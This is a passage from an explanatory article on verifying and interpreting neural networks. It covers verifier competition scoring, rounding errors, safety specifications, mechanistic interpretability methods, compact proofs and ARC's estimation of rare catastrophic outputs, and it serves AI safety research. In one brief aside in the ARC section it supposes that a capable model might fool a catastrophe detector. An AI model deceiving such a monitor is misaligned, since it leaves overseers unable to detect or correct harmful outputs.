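The two sentence classifiers are the closest the main track comes to language. One comes from work on recognising when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other from work on medical questions to chatbots. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden units classifies. The set S is the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence's variants, such as versions with typing errors or different wording. The proofs cover the small network but not the language model. A counterexample may be a point in the box that no real sentence would produce.

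Researchers have begun to work on larger text models. *ZonoGPT* (2026), from the team behind NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, proposes a way to represent sets of activations in GPT-style models. But researchers are still very far from proving a statement about a chatbot's behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. A 500-token reply takes 500 forward passes, each of which depends on the tokens chosen before it. The proofs about VGG-16 concern a single forward pass, and its 138 million weights are few by the standards of language models.

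### Proofs that fail in practice

Most verifiers reason about a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers round the result of each step.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that proofs should be about the network with rounded arithmetic rather than exact arithmetic, because people deploy the rounded one. The result of rounding can depend on the order of operations, and different machines may add the same numbers in different orders. In the common 32-bit format, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

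In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a condition on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tool NNV had reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, which put it first under strict scoring. With the tolerance, counterexamples contradicted 19 of those proofs and NNV came last.

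Some errors are harder to attribute to rounding. Every problem in one 2025 benchmark had a hidden counterexample, yet the verifier CORA reported proofs for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12. Kaulen and colleagues note that such answers probably indicate a bug. Strict scoring still gave both tools full credit for these incorrect proofs.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample to lie exactly within S and to break the condition when the organisers run it on a fixed software setup. If a counterexample breaks the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to reject another tool's proof. Under these rules, α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, NeuralSAT had 94 and another verifier, nnenum, had 58. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs.

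One remedy is to verify the code that actually runs, including its rounding, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that software verifiers don't scale well to large networks. Another is for verifiers to write out their proofs for a separate, simpler program to check, which the competition's organisers hope to require eventually. This would catch bugs in the verifier, but would catch rounding problems only if the proof accounted for rounding. At present, anyone can check a counterexample with one forward pass, but accepting a reported proof usually means trusting a large program.

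### The dispute over specifications

A proof is only as useful as the condition it establishes. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust but useless. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) deliberately call the conditions that researchers verify "properties" and not "specifications". Engineers can write useful conditions for ACAS Xu in terms of distances, angles and speeds, but nobody knows how to write a comparable condition for "does not help anyone build a weapon".

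*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proofs to an AI system's effects on the world. The approach requires a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines unacceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or finds a sound upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The world model needs only as much detail as the specification and intended use require, and where feasible it should overestimate the range of possible effects.

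VNN-COMP contains small versions of this idea. The drone benchmark in the table joins a controller to a model of the drone's motion, and its 80 questions are about whether the controller keeps the drone stable. α,β-CROWN answered all of them. But the model of the motion is a small neural network, trained to approximate the equations for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The proofs are about that network, and how closely a real drone matches it can only be found by measurement. Another benchmark, for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, replaces the camera with a network that generates images from the aircraft's position, so the proofs cover only images it can generate.

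Critics think this gap becomes unmanageable outside such engineering problems. Chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even perfect rules would be of little use without accurate data about the starting conditions. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he considers formally specifying biological harm far beyond the state of the art. He points out that it would require quantum chemistry and that the function of much human genetic material is still unknown.

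Dalrymple and colleagues would answer that a world model can be incomplete as long as it errs on the side of caution. This seems right for a drone, where engineers can add a margin for wind. It is less convincing for biology, because caution causes false alarms. If the model has to allow for everything an unfamiliar molecule might do, a system that designs new molecules will probably never satisfy the specification.

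Another reply is to verify a program instead of the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that people need not deploy powerful neural networks directly, because AI can write ordinary programs together with proofs that they are correct. He reports success rates for this kind of task of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and describes a project to verify the messaging app Signal. In another talk with the same title, he describes a toy example in which an automated method extracted a network's algorithm for addition as a Python program, which his group then proved correct for all numbers.

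Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software but doesn't see it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because such software couldn't compete with generally capable AI. The disagreement is therefore more about how much of what people want from AI a verified program could do than about whether such proofs are possible. A good conversation, for example, lacks the fairly clear specification that a messaging app has.

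AI has already made the proving itself much easier. AI systems now write long, machine-checked proofs of difficult mathematical theorems. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a verifier called vibecheck in two months. It was the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, solving 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, with no wrong answers.

Better provers help when somebody has written down a statement that is useful and true. But 61% of the statements about the sentence classifiers were false, and for those the developers would have to retrain the network or accept a weaker condition. AI can draft specifications, but people would still have to judge whether a draft describes the harm they want to prevent and whether the world model is accurate enough for the proof to apply.

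## Can a network's mechanism be read from its weights, and does that shorten proofs?

General-purpose verifiers don't use knowledge of how a network solves its task, and they may have to check a huge number of cases. Someone who understood the algorithm in the weights might be able to skip most of them, just as someone who knows that a formula treats x and y alike needs to check only half the combinations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such algorithms, but many of their methods depend on running the network. They have turned a recovered algorithm into a proof only for very small networks.

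### What an attention head looks for and what it copies

Attention heads are easier to read than MLP layers because most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Take a transformer with one layer, and let e_a and e_b be the embedding vectors of the current token a and another token b. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, and we ignore position and the division by √d, the score that determines how much attention b receives is

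(W_Q e_a)·(W_K e_b) = e_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K e_b.

The product W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E is therefore a table of this score for every pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues call it the head's query-key (QK) circuit. A second table, W_U W_O W_V W_E, is the output-value (OV) circuit. W_V produces the values, and W_O converts the head's result back into a vector for the residual stream. The OV table shows how much attending to b raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. If its largest entries are on the diagonal, the head copies, meaning it makes whatever token it attends to more likely to come next.

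Computing these tables takes no text and no forward pass. But the tables don't give the attention shares, which depend on the whole text. In deeper models, the residual stream also carries the output of earlier layers, so tables built from the embeddings describe only part of what a later head receives.

### Why MLP layers are harder

No single product of matrices describes an MLP layer. In the example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the product is (2, 0) when both units are on, (1, 1) when only the first is on, (1, −1) when only the second is on, and (0, 0) when both are off. Each additional unit can double the number of products. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that interpretability researchers have historically treated MLPs as irreducible because of their nonlinear functions.

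Another difficulty is superposition. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts overlapping combinations of neurons. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated things, and the weight between two neurons has no single meaning.

### Bilinear layers

One response is to replace the nonlinear function with one that is easier to analyse. Each unit of a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. With the weights of the example network, (1, 1) and (1, −1), a unit gives

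(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂².

This formula holds for every input, without any cases. More generally, any output of a bilinear layer can be written as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights. An eigendecomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, turns this into

λ₁(p₁·x)² + λ₂(p₂·x)² + …

Each p is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue λ gives the strength and sign of its effect. Because of the square, a pattern and its negative have the same effect.

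In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one such layer to recognise handwritten digits. For each digit, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero, and many of the leading patterns resembled pen strokes. They used the patterns to construct masks, without any forward passes, that made the network mistake other digits for a chosen one. They also trained a network to recognise whether an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative, and could recover this rule from one pattern calculated from the weights. Other researchers had recovered the same rule from an ordinary network, but they needed the training images and a hint.

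A digit classifier has one output for each class, so it is clear which outputs to analyse. A layer in the middle of a language model has no such labelled outputs, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of recurring features from a model's activations on a large amount of text. This step needs data and forward passes. In a model with 33 million weights, they found a feature that reverses the expected sentiment of the next word. It depended on a product of two signals, one for negations such as "not" and one for sentiment.

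The largest language model Pearce and colleagues analysed had 335 million weights. In the layer they examined, two patterns were enough to predict the strength of most features with a correlation above 0.75, counting only the inputs on which the feature was active. In tests on a small language model, bilinear layers performed about as well as common alternatives after the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion weights to bilinear layers with a small increase in loss, but they didn't interpret it.

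The exact formula covers one layer at a time. Two stacked bilinear layers multiply up to four inputs together, and ten layers multiply up to 1,024, so the method doesn't give a readable formula for a deep network. It also leaves a transformer's attention layers unchanged.

### Parameter decomposition

Another approach keeps the ordinary network and looks for better units than single weights or neurons. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reasoning: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. Parameter decomposition expresses each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

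W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The matrix uvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ, is called rank-one. Its output depends only on the input's component along v and is always a multiple of u. The method can use more subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms that overlap in the same neurons.

A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways. The method looks for one in which the network needs as few subcomponents as possible on any given input. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) measured this need by training a second network to assign each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. They multiplied each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and compared the network's output with the original. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance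 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between. Training rewards low importances and unchanged outputs. The researchers tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains why it isn't enough to test a decomposition by switching off all the unimportant components at once. A decomposition could pass that test by having a separate component for each training example, which produces the right output when everything else is off. It would reproduce the training data perfectly, but it would just be a lookup table. It fails if the output must also stay the same when any combination of unimportant components is on, because the components for other examples would interfere.

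Random combinations rarely include the most damaging ones, so the 2026 method also searches for combinations that change the output as much as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text. Editing one subcomponent by hand changed how the model predicts emoticons.

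The decomposition is still only approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the important subcomponents, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. The decomposition also isn't very robust. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so the predictions had little to do with the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, because a thorough search can exploit random interference that would almost never matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

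Nearly every step of this method requires running the model on text. A separate network assigns importances, taking the model's activations as its input. Judging from its published dimensions, that network has around 500 million weights, several times as many as the model it helps to explain. The subcomponents are made of weights, but the evidence about what they do comes from running the model.

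### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also train a network so that its weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

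For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues then searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit, which closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one, has only nine connections. One neuron in it detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string.

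Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average, causing the model to close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding the mechanism helped the researchers find a failure that an evaluator could easily have missed when choosing test inputs.

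Finding the circuits required examples of each task, many forward passes, and the average activations over the training text, which replaced the activations of the parts that the search removed. Gao and colleagues hope that people could eventually trace circuits from the connections alone. This seems feasible for the quotation-mark circuit, whose main components have only 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and Gao and colleagues think that circuit would be hard to trace without task data.

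Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, about 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a reliable rule, compared with about 10% in another sparse model, 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture, and 0.4% in a second ordinary model. Sparsity therefore helps a lot, but most nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

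Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and they had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train frontier models this way. They have begun to train sparse models that imitate an existing model's computations layer by layer, but an evaluator would also need evidence that the imitation is accurate.

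### From an interpretation to a proof

None of these projects produced a guarantee about a whole network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a task simple enough that they could measure whether understanding a network shortens proofs about it. The network receives K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

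Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

The QK and OV tables show that these models find the largest number mostly by attending to it and copying it. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, almost regardless of which number comes last in the sequence. Attention shares grow exponentially with the score, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. In a sequence with one 42, one 41 and two much smaller numbers, the 42 gets about 77% of the attention and the 41 gets nearly all the rest. The OV table has its largest entries on the diagonal for all but the smallest numbers, so the head copies what it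 attends to.

The theorems state that a model's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some value b. Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation, applied to any model with this architecture, never gives a number higher than the model's true accuracy. The other is a record of carrying out the calculation on a particular model's weights. The calculation is much the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. (They treated the arithmetic as exact and left rounding errors for later work.)

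The simplest proof is brute force, which runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. For K = 20 it would take about 2¹⁴⁸, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

### Replacing cases with bounds

A shorter proof uses the fact that these models have only two paths from input to output: the attention head, and a direct connection from the last token. Suppose we want to check that a particular wrong answer doesn't beat the right one. Let sᵢ be the attention score of the token at position i, let dᵢ be the advantage that copying this token gives to the wrong answer, and let c be the advantage from the direct path. The attention shares are proportional to exp(sᵢ) and add up to 1, so the wrong answer loses whenever

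Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)(dᵢ + c) < 0.

If we fix the last token and ignore position, each term in this sum depends only on the token at its own position. The sum is therefore largest when all the free positions hold the same token, the one with the largest term. So the proof only needs to consider sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Position has a small effect in these models, and the proof handles it by assuming the worst-case order.

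The number of cases now grows with 64³ times a small factor that depends on K, instead of with 64ᴷ. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. This is lower than the model's actual accuracy because the proof has to count an input as wrong, even if the model gets it right, whenever one of the simplified sequences might fail in the worst order.

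Brute force and the cubic proof are two of the paper's 102 strategies. The other 100 avoid checking every combination of three numbers and rely more heavily on the interpretation. Numbers well below the maximum get very little attention, so these proofs can group them and assume the worst copying behaviour of any member for the whole group. They can also use a single value, the largest possible effect of the direct path, for every last token.

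Like interval bounds, this throws away information about which worst cases can occur together. Gross and colleagues recover some of it with what they call the mean+diff trick. For example, suppose we need the smallest value of f(y) + g(y, z), where y and z are each 0 or 1. Let f be 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1. Let g be 10 or 11, depending on z, when y = 0, and 0 or 1 when y = 1. The true minimum is 10, but adding the separate minima of f and g gives 0. The trick moves the average of g over z into f, which then equals 10.5 for both values of y. What remains of g is at least −0.5, so the bound is 10. The trick works well when g barely depends on z, and the interpretation shows which parts of the model have this property.

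The table shows some of the results for K = 4, averaged over the 151 models, with operations rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Separate attention and direct paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that larger numbers get more attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
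| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | The same | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with low-rank QK | Also that the QK table is nearly rank-one | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank QK with a cheaper error bound | The same | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Moving from brute force to the cubic proof is still well worth the weaker guarantee, and increasingly so as K grows. For K = 20, where the brute-force proof was infeasible, the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. The further steps help less. The low-rank proofs save almost no computation at this size, partly because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the OV table without multiplying it out in full.

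The quality of the interpretation also affected the bounds. Among proofs that treat the QK table as nearly rank-one, the bounds tended to be better for models whose tables were closer to rank-one. This held even among proofs of the same length, although the relationship was fairly loose.

### Errors that add up

The QK table is a product of several matrices, and for these models the product is nearly rank-one, with its largest component about 620 times the size of the next. A very short proof would approximate each matrix separately and bound the small parts left over, without multiplying everything out. Gross and colleagues tried this and got a useless guarantee. They had no explanation of how the leftover parts combine, so the proof had to assume the worst combination at each multiplication. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

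If 1,000 leftover terms each have size 0.01 and random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3, but it is 10 if all the signs agree. In a deep network, each layer can add its own errors and amplify earlier ones. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, even a perfect understanding of the meaningful parts of a network wouldn't be enough to produce a short proof.

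Language models probably have the same problem. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a long enough search found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that ruined the model's predictions. A proof that used no information about these subcomponents except their size would have to allow for such combinations, even if they never occur when the model runs normally.

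*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) later extended compact proofs to a different kind of task. It studied small networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, such as the ways to rearrange a few objects. The verifier uses an interpretation of the network to build an idealised version of it. It calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised version, then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Where the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right.

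Wu and colleagues got meaningful guarantees for a majority of the networks they trained using their own interpretation. They had less success with an earlier interpretation by Stander and colleagues, in which neurons are constant on certain blocks of group elements. If this were exactly right, a proof could check only one element from each block, but gaps in the interpretation made a short proof difficult to construct.

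All of these networks are tiny, and researchers have not yet shown that the approach works at a useful scale. Gross and colleagues planned to study one-layer transformers next, with a ReLU MLP, trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face). They consider it an open question whether compact proofs can scale to larger models, and think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability scales.

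### Is a tight bound a fair test of an explanation?

Gross and colleagues suggest using proofs to grade interpretations, because a better interpretation should give a tighter bound for a proof of a given length. Interpretability needs a test like this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same kind of group-operation network. They also cite plausible explanations that turned out to have little to do with the model's internals. This mistake is harder to make with a proof, which must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four approaches using criteria from the philosophy of science, and they consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take many of these criteria into account.

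A bound's tightness means little unless we also consider the length of its proof, though, since brute force gives a perfect bound and explains nothing. Across all the strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, proofs that used more of the interpretation gave looser bounds, because they were also much shorter.

Even at a fixed length, the bound depends partly on the skill of the person writing the proof. The mean+diff trick raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% for the same models, with a proof of about the same length. Someone who hadn't thought of the trick might have concluded that the interpretation was poor.

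A correct explanation can also give a loose bound. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, the average accuracy hardly changed, which is good evidence that this effect is noise. A proof still has to allow for it. They argue that loose bounds reveal gaps in understanding, since a full explanation would include the reason why the noise is harmless. This is convincing if such a reason exists. But if the errors are harmless only because random errors usually cancel, there may be nothing more to understand, and the bound would still be loose.

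A tight bound from a short proof is strong evidence that an explanation has captured how the network achieves its accuracy, while a loose bound is only weak evidence against the explanation. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could assume typical errors instead of worst-case ones, which would give an estimate without the guarantee of a proof.

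## Can a network's average output be computed without sampling?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on estimates that, unlike proofs, don't have to allow for the worst case. It hopes to use them to work out how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the model never does so in testing. Its algorithms beat testing on random inputs for one simple class of networks, those with random weights.

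ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes what the estimates are for. Suppose a developer has a detector C that outputs 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of C(M(x)) over a distribution of inputs x is then the probability that the model M causes a catastrophe. The developer could train the model to make this number small, while a second process looks for input distributions that make it large. The usual way to estimate such an average is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs random inputs through the model and averages the results, but this is extremely slow if catastrophes are rare. (A capable model might also fool the detector, which ARC treats as a separate problem.)

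Knowing how the model and detector work could save a lot of computation. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions are all true of the model's output, and each is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding a single case by looking only at the detector's final output would take about 10¹⁸ samples. If we know about the three conditions, we can estimate how often each one holds separately, and a few million samples in total are enough for a rough answer.

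This works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A weaker connection could make catastrophes a thousand times more likely and still not show up in a few million samples. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the model's structure.

### The matching sampling principle

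ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that analyzing a network can estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation.

In ARC's full version, the network takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and the task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π, such that G meets three conditions when it receives the weights, π, c and a tolerance ε:

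1. Its running time is at most a constant multiple of the time for 1/ε² forward passes.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the output.
3. It is mechanistic, which loosely means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N, so with 1/ε² samples it is ε² times the variance.

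The explanation π is a string of data, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, that describes structure in the network for the estimator to use. ARC gives the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random samples are enough to detect the difference, so an estimator that doesn't sample needs another way to find it. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would then identify those ten bits, and the estimator would use its allotted time to check all 1,024 combinations. Without the explanation, it might not have time to discover which bits matter.

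This example also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. If there is time to cover 512 of the 1,024 cases, the estimator's error will be only somewhat smaller than that of 512 random samples. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

Without the context c, there would be only one average to estimate, and π could contain that number. The principle requires a single π to work for randomly chosen contexts, and π is too short to list the answers for all of them, so it has to contain something more generally useful.

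The principle only requires π to help an algorithm make good estimates, so people don't have to understand it. ARC expects explanations to be in a formal language and possibly as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. Researchers who trace circuits in language models, by contrast, want explanations that people can read.

### Finding the explanation during training

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". Under this version, every training algorithm T has an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant factor more time than T and produces a suitable π. E receives the same random seed as T, so it can follow the whole training process and add to the explanation as the network develops. If E took as long as T, it would double the total time, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding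 a catastrophe.

Theory offers a reason to watch training instead of analysing only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them alone would be hopeless. In a 2026 overview on ARC's website, one of its researchers gives this as the reason for recording structure as it forms. The argument concerns the worst case and doesn't show that ordinary training scrambles anything.

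The estimator doesn't need to be able to check the explanation π. ARC accepts this because the error condition in "train and explain" already covers the explanations that E produces, on average over the randomness of training. An outside evaluator who received π from a developer would have this assurance only if they could also confirm how the developer produced it.

### What "mechanistic" means

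ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The overview's working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. This applies to the network's parts as well as to the whole. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not conclude from this that they are correlated in general.

Suppose a network takes 30 bits as input, and a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0. Running the network on 100 inputs gives 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation should give 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million, because the runs cover only 100 of the billion or so possible inputs and the prediction of 0 still applies to the rest. This estimate looks absurd if the network always outputs 1. ARC responds that such a network would have a short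 explanation of why it always does so, and that the estimator may give 1 once it has that explanation.

So a mechanistic estimator can run the network on some inputs, even randomly chosen ones, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative. The mechanistic algorithm described below, however, doesn't run the network.

The boundary is unclear even in ARC's own work. To handle two activation functions other than ReLU, its researchers compute some one-variable averages by evaluating a formula at 100 fixed points, a step they concede is arguably not mechanistic. The summary of the ARC talk *Low probability estimation* describes the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but ARC would first have to define the principle's third condition. Until then, nobody can prove or refute the principle in full, though researchers can still test whether a particular algorithm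 meets the conditions on time and error.

The evidence so far consists of special cases, mostly problems with random parameters. The random problems need no explanation string because they have no learned structure to describe. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, its methods roughly match or beat sampling at estimating the share of solutions to random 3-SAT puzzles and the chance that a random point satisfies a set of random linear inequalities. They do less well on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones (the permanent is computed like the determinant, but without the minus signs). The conjecture is much broader and would imply, for example, that an algorithm could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

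### The example network

For the small example network,

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

we can calculate the average exactly. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 2. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of its ReLU is σ/√(2π). With σ = √2 this is 1/√π, so the mean of y is

2/√π ≈ 1.128.

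To compare this with sampling, we need the variance of y. The input to each ReLU has variance 2, and the average of the squared ReLU is half of that, or 1. Subtracting the squared mean, 1/π, gives each term a variance of 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.68. The two terms are independent, so the variance of y is about 1.36. The average of 1,000 samples therefore has a standard error of √(1.36/1,000) ≈ 0.037. Getting the mean right to three decimal places would take millions of samples, whereas the formula gives it to any number of digits.

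The calculation works because the input to each ReLU is exactly normal. This holds for the first layer of any MLP with normal inputs, since a weighted sum of normal variables is normal, but it no longer holds for the second layer.

Suppose we add a second layer that applies another ReLU to y. Because y is never negative, the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the true mean is still 1.128. But an estimator that used only the mean and variance of y, and assumed a normal distribution, would give y a 17% chance of being negative. It would estimate the mean of ReLU(y) as 1.232, 9% too high. In a deep network, each layer would add an error like this.

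The error is large here because y is the sum of only two terms. In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up hundreds or thousands of activations, so the total is close to normal by the central limit theorem. This suggests starting from a normal distribution at each layer and tracking the most important deviations from it.

### Cumulant propagation

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into an algorithm called cumulant propagation. ARC proposed the general method in 2022, but the details that make it competitive with sampling are new.

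Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders describe how three or more variables vary together in ways that the lower orders don't capture. The general definition writes the average of a product as a sum over all the ways to divide its factors into groups. For two and three variables this gives

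E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X,Y)

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

The same variable can appear more than once, so κ(X,X) is the variance of X, and κ(X,X,X) measures how lopsided its distribution is. All cumulants of order three and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they describe how a distribution differs from a normal one.

The algorithm propagates estimates of the cumulants up to a chosen maximum order K through the network. It starts with the input distribution, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.

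The linear step multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W. Their mean vector μ becomes Wμ, and their covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. In general, the algorithm multiplies the table of kth-order cumulants by W once for each of its k indices. This step introduces no new error. In the example network, the hidden units' inputs each have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 0 with each other.

**The activation step.** Applying ReLU is harder because it isn't linear. The algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the function as a sum of polynomials suited to a normal distribution with a given mean μ and variance σ²:

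φ(z) = Σₖ (1/k!) aₖ σᵏ Heₖ((z − μ)/σ).

The Hermite polynomials begin He₀(t) = 1, He₁(t) = t, He₂(t) = t² − 1 and He₃(t) = t³ − 3t. The coefficient aₖ is the average of the kth derivative of φ under that normal distribution, so a₀ is the average of φ itself. Cutting the series off at any degree gives the best polynomial approximation of that degree, measured by average squared error. For a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and variance 2, the first three terms are

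ReLU(z) ≈ 0.28 + 0.50z + 0.14z².

A Hermite expansion works because its coefficients already include the effects of the mean and variance, so the remaining terms involve only smaller quantities. A Taylor series would not work, because ReLU has no derivative at zero and, even for a smooth function, the series produces infinitely many terms that don't shrink as the network gets wider.

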